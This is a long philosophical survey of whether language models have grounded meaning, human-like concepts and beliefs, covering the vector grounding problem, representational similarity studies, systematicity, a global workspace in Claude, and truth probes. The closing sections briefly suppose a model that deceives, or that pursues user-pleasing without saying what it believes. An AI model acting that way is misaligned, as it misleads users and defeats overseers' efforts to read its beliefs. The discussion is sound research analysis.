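Piantadosi and Hill (2022) deny premise 1, that meaning requires a connection to the world outside language. They draw on conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of other concepts. Part of what "bachelor" means, for example, is that a bachelor is unmarried. People use their concepts when they write, so text contains a great deal of evidence about these roles, and a model could learn them from text alone.

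Piantadosi and Hill also observe that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although neither has a clear referent in the world. This is a good objection to the premise as a claim about every concept. It is weaker for "chicken", because that word does have a referent and the argument about factory farming depends on what happens to actual chickens.

Conceptual roles may also not determine what would make a sentence true. Putnam imagined a planet like ours except that its lakes and rain are a different liquid that looks and behaves like water. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, the word "water" would have had the same role on both. But in Putnam's view, people on each planet were talking about their own liquid.

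Millière and Buckner raise several further difficulties. If the whole network fixes each meaning, a change anywhere in it could change every meaning, which makes it hard to explain how anyone changes their mind. The woman who gave up chicken would not have reversed her old belief about buying it, because her new belief would involve a slightly different concept of chicken. A language model's statistics also may not amount to conceptual roles. Someone who accepts that Tom is a bachelor ought to accept that he is unmarried, whereas a model might link the two words merely because they often occur together. Finally, in Ned Block's version of the theory, the network has to connect sensory input with behaviour, but a language model has neither in any straightforward sense.

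Block wondered whether a concept's role is its content or only helps to determine it. For language models, the second view is more plausible. The way a model relates "chicken", "pain" and "cage" may well help to determine what its states represent, but something else has to connect those states with actual birds.

### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny premise 3, that a model's learning connects words only to other words. They call their version of Harnad's problem the vector grounding problem because language models work on vectors instead of symbols. The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of doing so.

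The condition on information is the easier one to meet. People write about the world they live in, and even the form of their sentences reflects it. For example, they tend to recount events in the order they happened and to put words for closely related things next to each other. A model that learns these patterns indirectly picks up information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Liétard and colleagues (2021), who did better than chance at recovering information about the coordinates of cities, and about which countries share a border, from several language models.

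It is harder to show that these states have the function of tracking the world, because next-token prediction seems to select only for states that track text. Millière and Buckner cite Butlin (2021) for this difficulty. If most of the training text repeats a popular mistake, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a state that leads the model to repeat the mistake is functioning correctly during pretraining.

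Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is that post-training changes what counts as success. The people who rank the model's answers prefer accurate ones, so the state that led it to repeat the mistake about the Wall now makes its answers worse. States that carry correct information persist because they make the answers accurate, and so they acquire the function of tracking the facts. The model can still make many mistakes, but they now count as mistakes about the world, not just as poor predictions of text.

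One weakness of this argument is that raters can reward only what they take to be true. If they also believe that the Wall is visible from the Moon, post-training will reinforce the mistake. The states' function may therefore be to track what raters accept. This resembles the dispute about the frog, with truth in place of food and raters' approval in place of small, dark, moving things. Someone who agrees with Millikan that the frog's state represents food can say that the model's states represent the facts, because approval was useful as a guide to accuracy. Someone who sides with Neander has reason to be less sure. The problem would be smaller where software checks the result directly, for example by running a program the model has written.

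Grindrod (2024) objects that it would be odd for a "relatively marginal procedure" to determine whether a model has intentionality, when pretraining accounts for most of what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having intentionality, since many simple organisms have states with content, and a complicated system could produce impressive output without having such states.

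That reply is fair, but the objection about the frog formed by chance also applies to their view. They accept that if a network's random starting weights happened to match those of a fully trained chatbot, its states would represent nothing until the network had some training of its own. Whether a state is about birds would therefore depend partly on the model's past, and no test of its present behaviour or weights could establish it on its own.

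More tentatively, they argue that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a network of limited size will often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. Their clearest example is Othello-GPT, which predicted moves by tracking the board. But they concede that Othello has strict rules and a fixed set of pieces, and that a network trained on ordinary text could track situations this way only in limited domains.

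According to Millière and Buckner, who cite Williams (2025), it is also controversial whether full-sized language models exploit structural correspondences with the real world, as Othello-GPT exploits the match between its internal states and the board. A model's internal arrangement of cities might match the map only because it matches the way people write about cities. To show that the match with the map matters, researchers would need tasks at which the model succeeds because it has the geography right.

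*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what this kind of grounding is worth if it isn't evidence that the model understands language. The grounding would at least provide a standard by which a state could be wrong about chickens. Without one, a machine couldn't have a false belief about them.

### Cameras and bodies

Harnad proposed connecting symbols to sensory representations, so that "dog" would be linked to stored traces of how dogs look. A camera could supply such traces, but Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this connects one representation with another and doesn't explain what makes the visual one about dogs. Pictures in the Chinese dictionary would help a human learner, but only because the learner can already see what they show. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that the connection between representations and things is the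 one that matters, but argues that Coelho Mollo and Millière have not solved the problem.

On their account, a model's states can be about the world without cameras or a body, because post-training can give a text-only model states with the right function. Cameras and a body are not enough on their own either. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken request into steps that a robot can carry out. The robot moves real objects, but its successes and failures never change the language model's weights, so they give the model's states no new function.

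Coelho Mollo and Millière also doubt that CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, has states about the world, because its training rewarded only correct matches. This argument is less convincing, because if predicting Othello moves can select for states that track the board, matching captions to photographs should select for states that track what is in the photographs.

Having a body can affect whether a model's states are about the world if the body's successes and failures shape the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, discuss newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and records of movement. At least some of these systems' internal states persist because they help the robot achieve a particular result. When the result itself determines success, a mistake shared by raters matters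 less, because a badly placed cup, for example, will fall over even if every rater believes it is secure.

The other replies differ on the role of senses and bodies. If words inherit their reference through a chain of use, a model doesn't need a camera to refer to Marie Curie, and a camera alone wouldn't make it a member of the linguistic community. But on Block's version of conceptual role semantics, sensory input and behaviour are part of what gives concepts their meaning, so a camera and a body could supply something a text-only model lacks.

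Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their post that training could lead a model to track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but don't correspond to human concepts. The state that leads the model to leave chicken off the menus might track something real about the birds that isn't quite what we mean by suffering.

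## How closely machine representations resemble human ones

Researchers often call a model's representations "human-like", but the term can mean at least four things, and good evidence for one may not support another.

### Four kinds of likeness

Two systems may represent the same things, treat the same things as similar, represent things in the same format, or use their representations for the same purpose. They can be alike in any one of these ways without being alike in the others.

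| Likeness in | What has to match | A case where the rest differs |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The things represented | A cook's drawings of vegetables, with tomatoes beside onions for planning meals, and a botanist's written list of the same vegetables, with tomatoes beside potatoes for classifying plants |
| Similarity | Which things are close together and which are far apart | A map of four towns along a road, and a list of four sisters' birthdays with gaps in the same proportions |
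| Format | How the representation is put together | A recipe and a rental contract, both in English sentences |
| Use | What the representation helps the system to do | One sailor's memory of how the coast looks, and another's written list of compass bearings, each of which gets its owner home |

To follow the argument about chicken as a person does, a model would need representations that resemble human ones in content, because the argument is about birds and pain, and in use, because the conclusion has to affect what the model does. Whether the model and the person represent the same things as similar matters less directly, but researchers have studied this a great deal because they can measure it without knowing how either system works inside.

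### Representational similarity analysis

Nobody can match the neurons in a person's brain one to one with the units in a network, so representational similarity analysis compares relations between items instead. Researchers measure how similarly each system represents the two items in every pair, then check whether the two sets of similarities agree.

In this made-up example, a person rates each pair of words from 0 to 10. The model's score is the cosine similarity between its activations for the two words, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

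| Pair | Person's rating | Model's figure | Person's rank | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf | 9 | 0.80 | 1 | 2 |
| car, truck | 8 | 0.85 | 2 | 1 |
| dog, car | 4 | 0.30 | 3 | 4 |
| dog, truck | 3 | 0.35 | 4 | 3 |
| wolf, truck | 2 | 0.20 | 5 | 5 |
| wolf, car | 1 | 0.15 | 6 | 6 |

The two scales differ, so it makes sense to compare the ranks. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

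where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Four pairs differ by one rank and two don't differ at all, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical.

A very crude system can match the person almost as closely. Suppose it registers only whether a thing has wheels. It treats the dog and the wolf as alike, the car and the truck as alike, and the other four pairs as equally unlike. If we give tied pairs their average rank, its correlation with the person's ranking is still 0.83. When a study uses only a few items from very different categories, one broad distinction can produce most of the correlation, so a good study needs many items, including plenty from the same category.

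Even a perfect correlation doesn't show how a system works. Imagine two programs that both reproduce the person's six ratings exactly. One stores only the six numbers. The other stores features of each item, such as fur, wheels and living with people, and calculates the ratings from them. Now suppose the dog turns out to be a robot on wheels. In the program with features, one change to the dog's record makes it more like both the car and the truck. The other program stores only numbers for pairs and has no record of the dog, so someone would have to work out each new number by hand. People are more like the program with features, but we could learn that only by intervening on the two programs, because their original ratings are identical.

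### Which objects go together

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison, covering 1,854 common objects, in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. On each trial, a person or a model picked the odd one out of three objects. The researchers used a sample of 4.7 million of the more than a billion possible trios. The human choices came from an earlier study, in which 12,340 people looked at photographs. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 also received photographs, whereas GPT-3.5 received a short description of each object. Both models are now several generations old.

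The researchers used each system's choices to work out 66 numbers for every object, one for each dimension, so that objects the system tended to keep together had similar numbers. Most of the dimensions were easy to interpret. An almond, for example, scored highly on one for food, and a satellite scored highly on ones for electronics and flying. The numbers correctly predicted 57% of GPT-3.5's choices on new trios, 63% of Gemini's and 64% of people's, compared with 33% by chance. No method could have predicted every choice, because the same trio does not always get the same answer.

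Of the 66 dimensions, 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. Both models and people had dimensions for animals, food and technology. People also had dimensions for red, white and black, which GPT-3.5 lacked, while GPT-3.5 separated fruit from vegetables and livestock from wild animals. Part of this difference probably comes from the test, which gave people photographs and GPT-3.5 dictionary definitions, and a definition of a fire engine may not mention that it is red. Du and colleagues accept that descriptions of the specific photographs would have brought GPT-3.5's choices closer to people's.

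A bigger limitation is that the study is about representations, but the choices it analyses are outputs. For two open models, the researchers also compared activations directly. Similarities based on choices correlated with those based on activations at only 0.55 in Llama 3.1 and 0.38 in Qwen2-VL. In Qwen2-VL, the choices also matched human judgements much better than the activations did (0.70 compared with 0.42). The activations came from just one part of each model, so other parts may match more closely. But the gap is a good reason not to treat a model's answers about similarity as a direct measure of its internal states.

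### Knowing that roses smell

People learn about flowers by smelling and picking them as well as by reading about them. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a concept a model can learn without sensory or bodily experience. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words on scales that thousands of people had already used to rate them. Seven scales covered qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Six covered the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five covered actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or torso.

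The researchers then checked whether each of four models agreed with individual people as well as another person would. They found no evidence that the model fell short of human agreement in 16 of 28 combinations of model and scale for the general scales, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. GPT-4 accounted for all six successes with the senses and actions.

Representational similarity analysis, which compares words on several scales at once, gave a broadly similar result. The method is useful here because a single scale can mislead. Xu and colleagues point out that pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta is much more like noodles once taste and appearance count too. The OpenAI models matched people slightly less well on the senses than on the general scales, and far less well on actions. The Google models matched people much less well on both the senses and actions than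 on the general scales.

The general scales may make the models look more human than they are. At least one of the prompts asked how exciting "human beings think each word is", so the model's task was to predict people's opinions. A model may know that people find funerals unpleasant without representing funerals as unpleasant in the way people do. On pleasantness, all four models agreed with individual people better than those people agreed with one another. We would expect that from a system that had learned the average opinion, since a person's opinion is usually closer to the average than to another person's.

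GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were largest on the scales most closely related to vision, and the strength of that relation accounted for about 70% of the differences in improvement between scales. For Gemini's gains over PaLM, the figure was 26%. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 surely differed in other ways too, and Xu and colleagues say the companies disclosed too little about training for anyone to isolate the effect of images.

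Pictures can teach a model about more than appearances. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) found that models trained only on images did about as well as language models, even on attributes such as what an object is for. That is plausible, because a hammer's shape gives many clues to how people use it. People can also make up for a missing sense. Xu and colleagues cite research in which people born with limited vision represented colours much as sighted people do.

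Interoception, the sense of what is happening inside one's own body, is the relevant sense for the argument about chicken because it is central to a person's idea of pain. GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini all fell short of human agreement on six senses, including interoception. That shortfall doesn't prevent a model from representing the fact that chickens feel pain, but its representation may lack something that a person's has.

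### Comparisons with brains

Researchers can run the same kind of analysis on brain activity by checking whether pictures that are similar for a model also produce similar activity in a brain region. Du and colleagues used brain scans of four people who had looked at photographs of natural scenes. GPT-3.5's dimensions matched the scans about 60% as well as the 66 dimensions from human choices did, and Gemini's about 85% as well. When the researchers instead used the dimensions to predict activity in each small volume of the brain, GPT-3.5's did 90% as well as the human dimensions, and Gemini's almost equalled them. How brain-like a model seems therefore depends a good deal on the method.

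The match was best in regions that respond particularly to scenes, bodies or faces. This raises the problem with the wheels again, because a system that did little more than sort pictures into people, places and everything else might match those regions fairly well without sharing much else with the brain.

When a model and the brain do match, it is also unclear what they have in common. In *Representations in vision and language converge*, 63 people judged the similarity of 100 photographs and, separately, of 100 captions for them. The two sets of judgements agreed, and both predicted activity in much the same network of brain regions while people viewed the photographs. If judgements about captions can predict how a brain responds to photographs, a language model could do so too just by capturing what the scenes are about. The model and the brain would then be alike in which scenes they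 represent as similar, and perhaps in the content of those representations, but this would tell us little about whether the model processes anything the way the brain does.

### Jerry, Paul and the format of thought

It is harder to assess whether the two are alike in format, because nobody is certain what format human thoughts have. Fodor held that people think in a language of thought, in which simple representations combine into complex ones much as words combine into sentences. The meaning of a complex representation depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together, a principle called compositionality. This would explain how we can think endless new thoughts with a limited stock of concepts.

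In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this idea to argue that neural networks face a dilemma:

1. Human thought is systematic. For example, whoever can think that Jerry loves Paul can think that Paul loves Jerry.
2. Thought is systematic because the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements, and thinking follows rules that depend on the arrangement.
3. A neural network either has representations and processes of this kind or it does not.
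4. If it does not, it cannot explain why thought is systematic. Training might enable it to represent both thoughts, but different training could have enabled it to represent only one.
5. If it does, it is only another way of building a symbolic system.
6. Therefore, neural networks either fail to explain human thought or add nothing to the symbolic explanation.

McCarthy's advice taker would pass this test easily. If it can store loves(Jerry, Paul), it can store loves(Paul, Jerry), because the same rules govern both. A chatbot also handles both sentences, but this doesn't refute premise 4, because its training text contains many sentences about who loves whom.

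Researchers have therefore trained networks on artificial data and tested them on combinations that the data left out. Millière and Buckner describe two kinds of test. One puts a familiar word in a new position. For example, a network trained on sentences where "hedgehog" is only ever the subject has to process one where it is the object. Standard transformers, the type of network behind current language models, do this almost perfectly. The other kind requires a new structure, such as a longer chain of phrases like "the cake on the plate on the table". Yao and Koller (2022) found that transformers failed these tests almost completely. But Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) traced much of the failure to accidental features of the test's notation. When they removed these features without changing the meanings, transformers did considerably better.

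Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023) tried to teach a transformer to be systematic. They trained it on many small, randomly generated tasks, each with its own rules, so memorising the answers to one task did not help with the next. The network had to work out the rules of each new miniature language from a few examples. For instance, if "zup" means jump, "mib" means clap and "zup olo" means jump three times, someone who has grasped the rule will clap three times on reading "mib olo". On new tasks of following instructions, the network was as accurate as people and made some of the same kinds of error.

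Critics, including Goodale and Mascarenhas (2023) and Woydt and colleagues (2025), replied that the network had not learned general rules. It failed on trivial variations of structures it had learned, its success depended on which label went with which meaning, and it could not handle more repetitions than appeared in its training. Millière and Buckner say the disagreement depends on whether the network should match an ideal symbolic system or actual people, who aren't perfectly systematic either. People are the right standard for judging how human-like the network is. But the failure with repetitions still counts against it, because a person who can clap three times on request will have no trouble with four. Lake and Baroni used special training, so their result shows what a transformer can learn, not what a typical chatbot does.

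Researchers can also look inside a network for the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought was necessary. A system that merely records that Jerry, Paul and loving are involved can't distinguish Jerry loving Paul from Paul loving Jerry. It needs variable binding, a way of attaching each item to its role. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a transformer trained on artificial data had developed circuits for this, which used its vectors as a kind of addressable memory. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found a different mechanism in actual language models. Given the text "Jerry lives in Oslo and Paul lives in Lima", the model adds one vector, as a label, to its representations of both Jerry and Oslo, and another to those of Paul and Lima. It can then work out where Jerry lives by finding the city with the same label. If this explanation is right, swapping the two cities' labels should make the model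 place Jerry in Lima.

These findings weaken premise 4 by showing how training can give a network the structure it needs, though not every network has to acquire it. They also make premise 5 less obvious. In a symbolic program, "Jerry" is a separate symbol that stays the same wherever it occurs, whereas a network adds the label and the name together into one vector that also holds much other information. The network's mechanism may work well for short texts and fail for complicated ones. Such a system would be partly symbolic. Millière and Buckner report that it is still disputed whether it has a language of thought.

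People may not think entirely in a language of thought, either. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found that people took longer to recognise a drawn object the further it had been turned, as if they were rotating a picture in their heads. So a network whose representations aren't sentence-like could still resemble some human thinking.

### Making the same mistakes

Shared errors can be better evidence than shared correct answers that machines and people use their representations in similar ways. Two students who both get full marks in a test may have used different methods, but two who make the same unusual mistakes probably worked in a similar way or copied from each other.

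People often mistakenly judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Many accept the argument "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly", although the flowers that fade quickly might not include any roses. They are less likely to accept "All dogs are animals, and some animals lay eggs, so some dogs lay eggs", which has the same form. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter on reasoning a content effect. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) cites work by Lampinen and colleagues (2024) that found content effects in language models too.

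Content effects count against the idea that a model is a perfect logic machine with a human manner. They also suggest that what a model has learned about roses can affect how it handles an argument about them, as happens in people. But the model may instead be copying human mistakes. It learned from text by people who make them, and a believable conclusion is likely to appear in text whether or not it follows from what came before. One could try to separate these explanations by first telling the model about a planet where all roses last for centuries. If it then became less likely to accept the argument about roses, the effect would depend on what it currently represented about them and not just on which sentences are common.

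### A global workspace in Claude

Research on how information moves inside a model gives more direct evidence about how representations are used. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars first proposed, the brain contains many specialised processors that mostly work without our awareness. At any time, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all the processors can read it. We can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it. For example, a driver can tell you which exit she is looking for, but not much about how she keeps the car in its lane.

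Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the research. They began with the idea that we can report whatever is in the workspace, so they searched for representations that the model was in a position to put into words. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

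J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h stands for the activations, t for the position of a token, and t′ for the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in layer ℓ affects the final layer. E is an average over positions and 1,000 samples of text, which the researchers used to find what a state tends to make the model output in general rather than in one particular text. Multiplying a layer's activations by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual last step gives every token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activations dispose the model to output, now or later.

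In one experiment, the researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" scored highly just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the soccer direction in the activations with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". The J-space is their name for the part of the activations made up of a few such directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in a layer's activations.

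The small part of a concept's representation that lies in the J-space has a disproportionate effect on the model's answers. The researchers split each concept's representation into this part, typically 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the remainders at the same strength.

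The researchers identified the J-space by its effects on words, so it isn't surprising that the J-space affects what the model reports. The results about what the model does without writing it out are more interesting. When the researchers asked the model to calculate 3² − 2 while copying out a sentence about a painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the J-space, although the model wrote only the sentence. The model could also use grammar without representing it in the J-space. When it continued a passage with an adjective, the word "adjective" was absent from the J-space, but the word appeared there when the model was asked which part of speech would come next.

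Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe an experiment that separates these two kinds of processing. While the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When questioned, the model said the passage was in French and gave the franc, rather than the peseta, as the country's currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Similarly, removing the leading contents of the J-space left most basic abilities intact but damaged flexible reasoning.

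In another test, the model read a passage that hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. It was then asked to name either that country or a different one. When the researchers removed "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space, the model could still name France when asked for the country, but when asked for a different one, it wrongly named France about five times as often as before. Deliberately avoiding an answer seems to depend on the J-space in a way that giving it does not.

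These results are much stronger evidence than a similarity table that machines and humans use their representations in similar ways, because when the researchers changed particular contents, several kinds of behaviour changed as the theory would predict. However, the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and nearly all of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which gives some reassurance about the method but does not repeat the main experiments. Dehaene and Naccache have expertise in the theory of the workspace in the brain, but they also have an interest in its success because they helped to develop it.

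They nevertheless list several differences. In the brain, signals travel back and forth between regions and can sustain a thought, whereas in Claude they pass through the layers in one direction for each token. The model can partly make up for this by reading the text it has just written. Activity in the brain's workspace also jumps suddenly when something enters awareness, which neuroscientists call ignition. In later tests with ambiguous evidence, the J-space did settle abruptly on one interpretation, but it is unclear how far this resembles ignition. The J-space may also hold more than a person can keep in mind. Up to 25 tokens can be active at once, although many overlap, and the number of separate ideas seems closer to six.

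Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and their evidence about how it uses its representations does not depend on the answer. A difference in memory matters more for the argument about chicken. As Dehaene and Naccache point out, Claude has no lasting memory of particular events, since a conversation leaves its weights unchanged. A woman who becomes convinced on Monday that chickens suffer can recall that thought when she plans a meal on Friday. Claude might have the same thought in its J-space on Monday and use it to plan a menu, but by Friday it would need the argument in its context window again.

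## When a representation counts as a belief

A model can represent chickens as suffering without believing that they suffer, just as a novelist can represent a murder in detail without thinking that it happened. To believe something is to take it to be true. Beliefs also guide action by combining with desires. Someone who believes that chickens suffer, and wants not to pay for suffering, has a reason to buy something other than chicken, whereas someone who only imagines that they suffer has no such reason.

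A person can believe something without thinking about it. A woman who is asleep still believes that Paris is in France. Philosophers call this a dispositional belief, and they call it occurrent while she is thinking about it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a language model would store dispositional representations in its weights and carry occurrent ones in its activations.

### Three theories of belief

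Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. Representationalists, including Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that the believer must have an internal state that represents what is believed and plays the right causal part in reasoning and action. Dispositionalists hold that someone believes the ice on a pond is thick if they are disposed to behave as if it were, for example by walking across it. Interpretationists, including Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it.

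Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. A man who walks round the pond may think the ice is thin, or he may think it is thick and want the exercise. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true.

In 1979 McCarthy argued that people can reasonably attribute beliefs even to a thermostat, such as the belief that the room is too cold. He saw little practical need to do so, because we already know how a thermostat works, and thought attributing beliefs was most useful for machines we only partly understand. Dennett described how the designer of one chess program said that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. Nobody had written that rule into the rival program, which tended to bring its queen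 out early because of how its other rules worked together.

The theories also differ about people whose actions don't match their words. Suppose a manager sincerely says that older staff learn new software as quickly as younger staff, but always gives new software to the younger ones.

| Case | Representationalist | Dispositionalist | Interpretationist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thermostat "believes" the room is too cold | Probably not, because the bent strip does not combine with other states in anything like reasoning | Yes, but only in a very thin sense, because it can do just one thing about it | Only if this explains more than the mechanism does |
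| The chess program "believes" it should get its queen out early | Not unless some internal state represents the rule | Yes, if it reliably tends to do so | Yes, if this helps to predict its moves |
| The manager believes that older staff learn as quickly | It depends on which of his internal states plays the part of a belief, and he may have two that conflict | Partly, because he has some of the right dispositions and lacks others | It depends on what makes the best sense of everything he says and does |

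If behaving as if something were so is enough for belief, even a thermostat has beliefs. The chess program is a problem for representationalists, because people have many beliefs that they have never put into words. You probably believe that no elephant has ever worn your shoes, although you had never thought about it until now. A representationalist can answer that you infer this from beliefs you have stored, but the chess program doesn't infer its rule about the queen from anything.

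The manager is the most relevant case for chatbots, since a model might tell one user that chickens suffer terribly and then plan a week of chicken dinners for another. It seems more accurate to say that the manager half believes what he says than to say that he does or doesn't believe it.

### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking inside the model. Researchers can find out what a person believes by offering bets for real money, but nobody can pay a language model, and it is unclear whether it would care about the money. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter a model's activations far more precisely than they can a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that works like a tag. It would mark a sentence as true or false, or give it some level of confidence,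 and the model would use it in deciding what to write. They propose four conditions, and the better a state meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like:

- Accuracy: the tag should mostly be right on questions the model ought to be able to answer.
- Coherence: the tags should be roughly consistent. If the model tags "Paris is in France" as true, it should tag "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence should not change its tag.
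- Uniformity: the same kind of tag should work for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and plants.
- Use: the model should rely on the tag, so that changing it changes the output in a suitable way.

People have plenty of false beliefs, but Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because they want beliefs to help explain why language models do so well, and true beliefs would. They also compare attributing beliefs to a model with interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. You would start with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, before harder ones, such as monetary policy. You would assume that the speaker is mostly right about the obvious matters, because otherwise you could not connect her words with anything.

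Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for beliefs than for grammar, where researchers know which verb the model should choose after they change its activations. The effect of a belief depends on the model's other goals. A model needs to represent the truth whether its goal is to deceive or to inform, but it will write something quite different in each case.

No single condition is enough, as early attempts to build a lie detector for language models showed. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the model's activations, on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". The probes were very accurate, but the sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) added some, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance, depending on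 the layer and training method. The probes failed even after some training on other negated sentences.

Some probes evidently detect something that goes with truth in simple affirmative sentences but is not truth. For example, a probe that detected only whether "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together would also classify "Paris is not the capital of France" as true. Burns and colleagues (2022) relied on coherence instead, so researchers don't need to know the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer won't think it both even and odd. But other properties are coherent too, so a state that tracks what most Westerners believe could pass the test just as well as one that tracks what the model believes.

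Later results are more encouraging. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that large enough models separate true from false statements along a direction in their activations, and that changing the activations can make a model treat a true statement as false (described in Friedman and Duede, 2026, *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*). Bürger and colleagues found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. This may explain the earlier failure, because a probe trained only on affirmative sentences cannot distinguish the two directions.

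Even a good truth probe might not help much with the argument about chicken. Researchers can train and check a probe only on settled questions, and it is not settled whether buying factory-farmed chicken is wrong. To find out whether a model believes it is wrong, they would have to trust that a probe trained on statements about cities and penguins also works for ethics.

### Belief and acceptance

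Friedman and Duede doubt more generally that probes can distinguish believing something from accepting it. The philosopher Michael Bratman used "acceptance" for treating something as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. For example, a builder drawing up a budget may accept that timber prices will rise by a fifth, because running out of money would ruin her, even though she would bet that they won't. Her assumption guides what she does and has to fit with her other assumptions, much as a belief would.

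If someone else agreed to cover any extra cost, the builder would drop her assumption, although she would have learned nothing new about timber. Beliefs, by contrast, should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does. They propose combining internal methods with tests of behaviour in many different settings.

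Their distinction helps in assessing *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that beliefs drive models' answers. The researchers gave Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B questions along with false suggestions, for example that according to an encyclopedia, the capital of France is New York. While the model wrote out its working, they copied its activations into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the resulting text mentioned Paris or New York. The more layers and steps at which this produced "Paris", the more dominant they took the belief in Paris to be. By slightly strengthening one of the two candidates in the activations, they steered the final answer with a success rate of 66.7% to 85.4%.

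This is good evidence that the states affect the answer, but it is doubtful that they are beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in response to an input, so a state that stands for New York counts as a belief about the capital of France. But New York is a city, and a city can't be true or false. Someone can also have New York in mind because they are denying that it is the capital. The researchers averaged over all of the model's working to reduce the effect of passing mentions, but a model that argued at length against New York might still score highly. Some of the prompts also told the model to treat the user's claims as authoritative. A person who followed that instruction would answer "New York" without believing it, and the builder's attitude to timber prices would be a better comparison than belief.

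### Whether models behave steadily enough

Goldstein and Levinstein find some signs of purposeful action in language models. In one bargaining game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and another accepts or refuses. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously played the second role. More recent agents, which can use code editors and web browsers, break a programming job into parts, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes there is a bug in a certain file and wants the tests to pass.

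There are reasons for caution, however. The user sets the agent's goal, and each session usually starts with no memory of earlier ones. The agent's behaviour also depends on its pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request, and these may not form one coherent set of desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat is instability, because a slight change in the wording of a question can lead a model to behave very differently. If a model answers that a patient probably has a disease, then advises against a test when someone rephrases the question, it is hard to tell what the model believes. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or perhaps the model has one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and does not always say what it believes. This second explanation would be hard to test, since almost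 any inconsistency would fit it. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that nobody has yet shown that language models have stable enough dispositions to act, and they call for research on how much the models' behaviour varies with the prompt.

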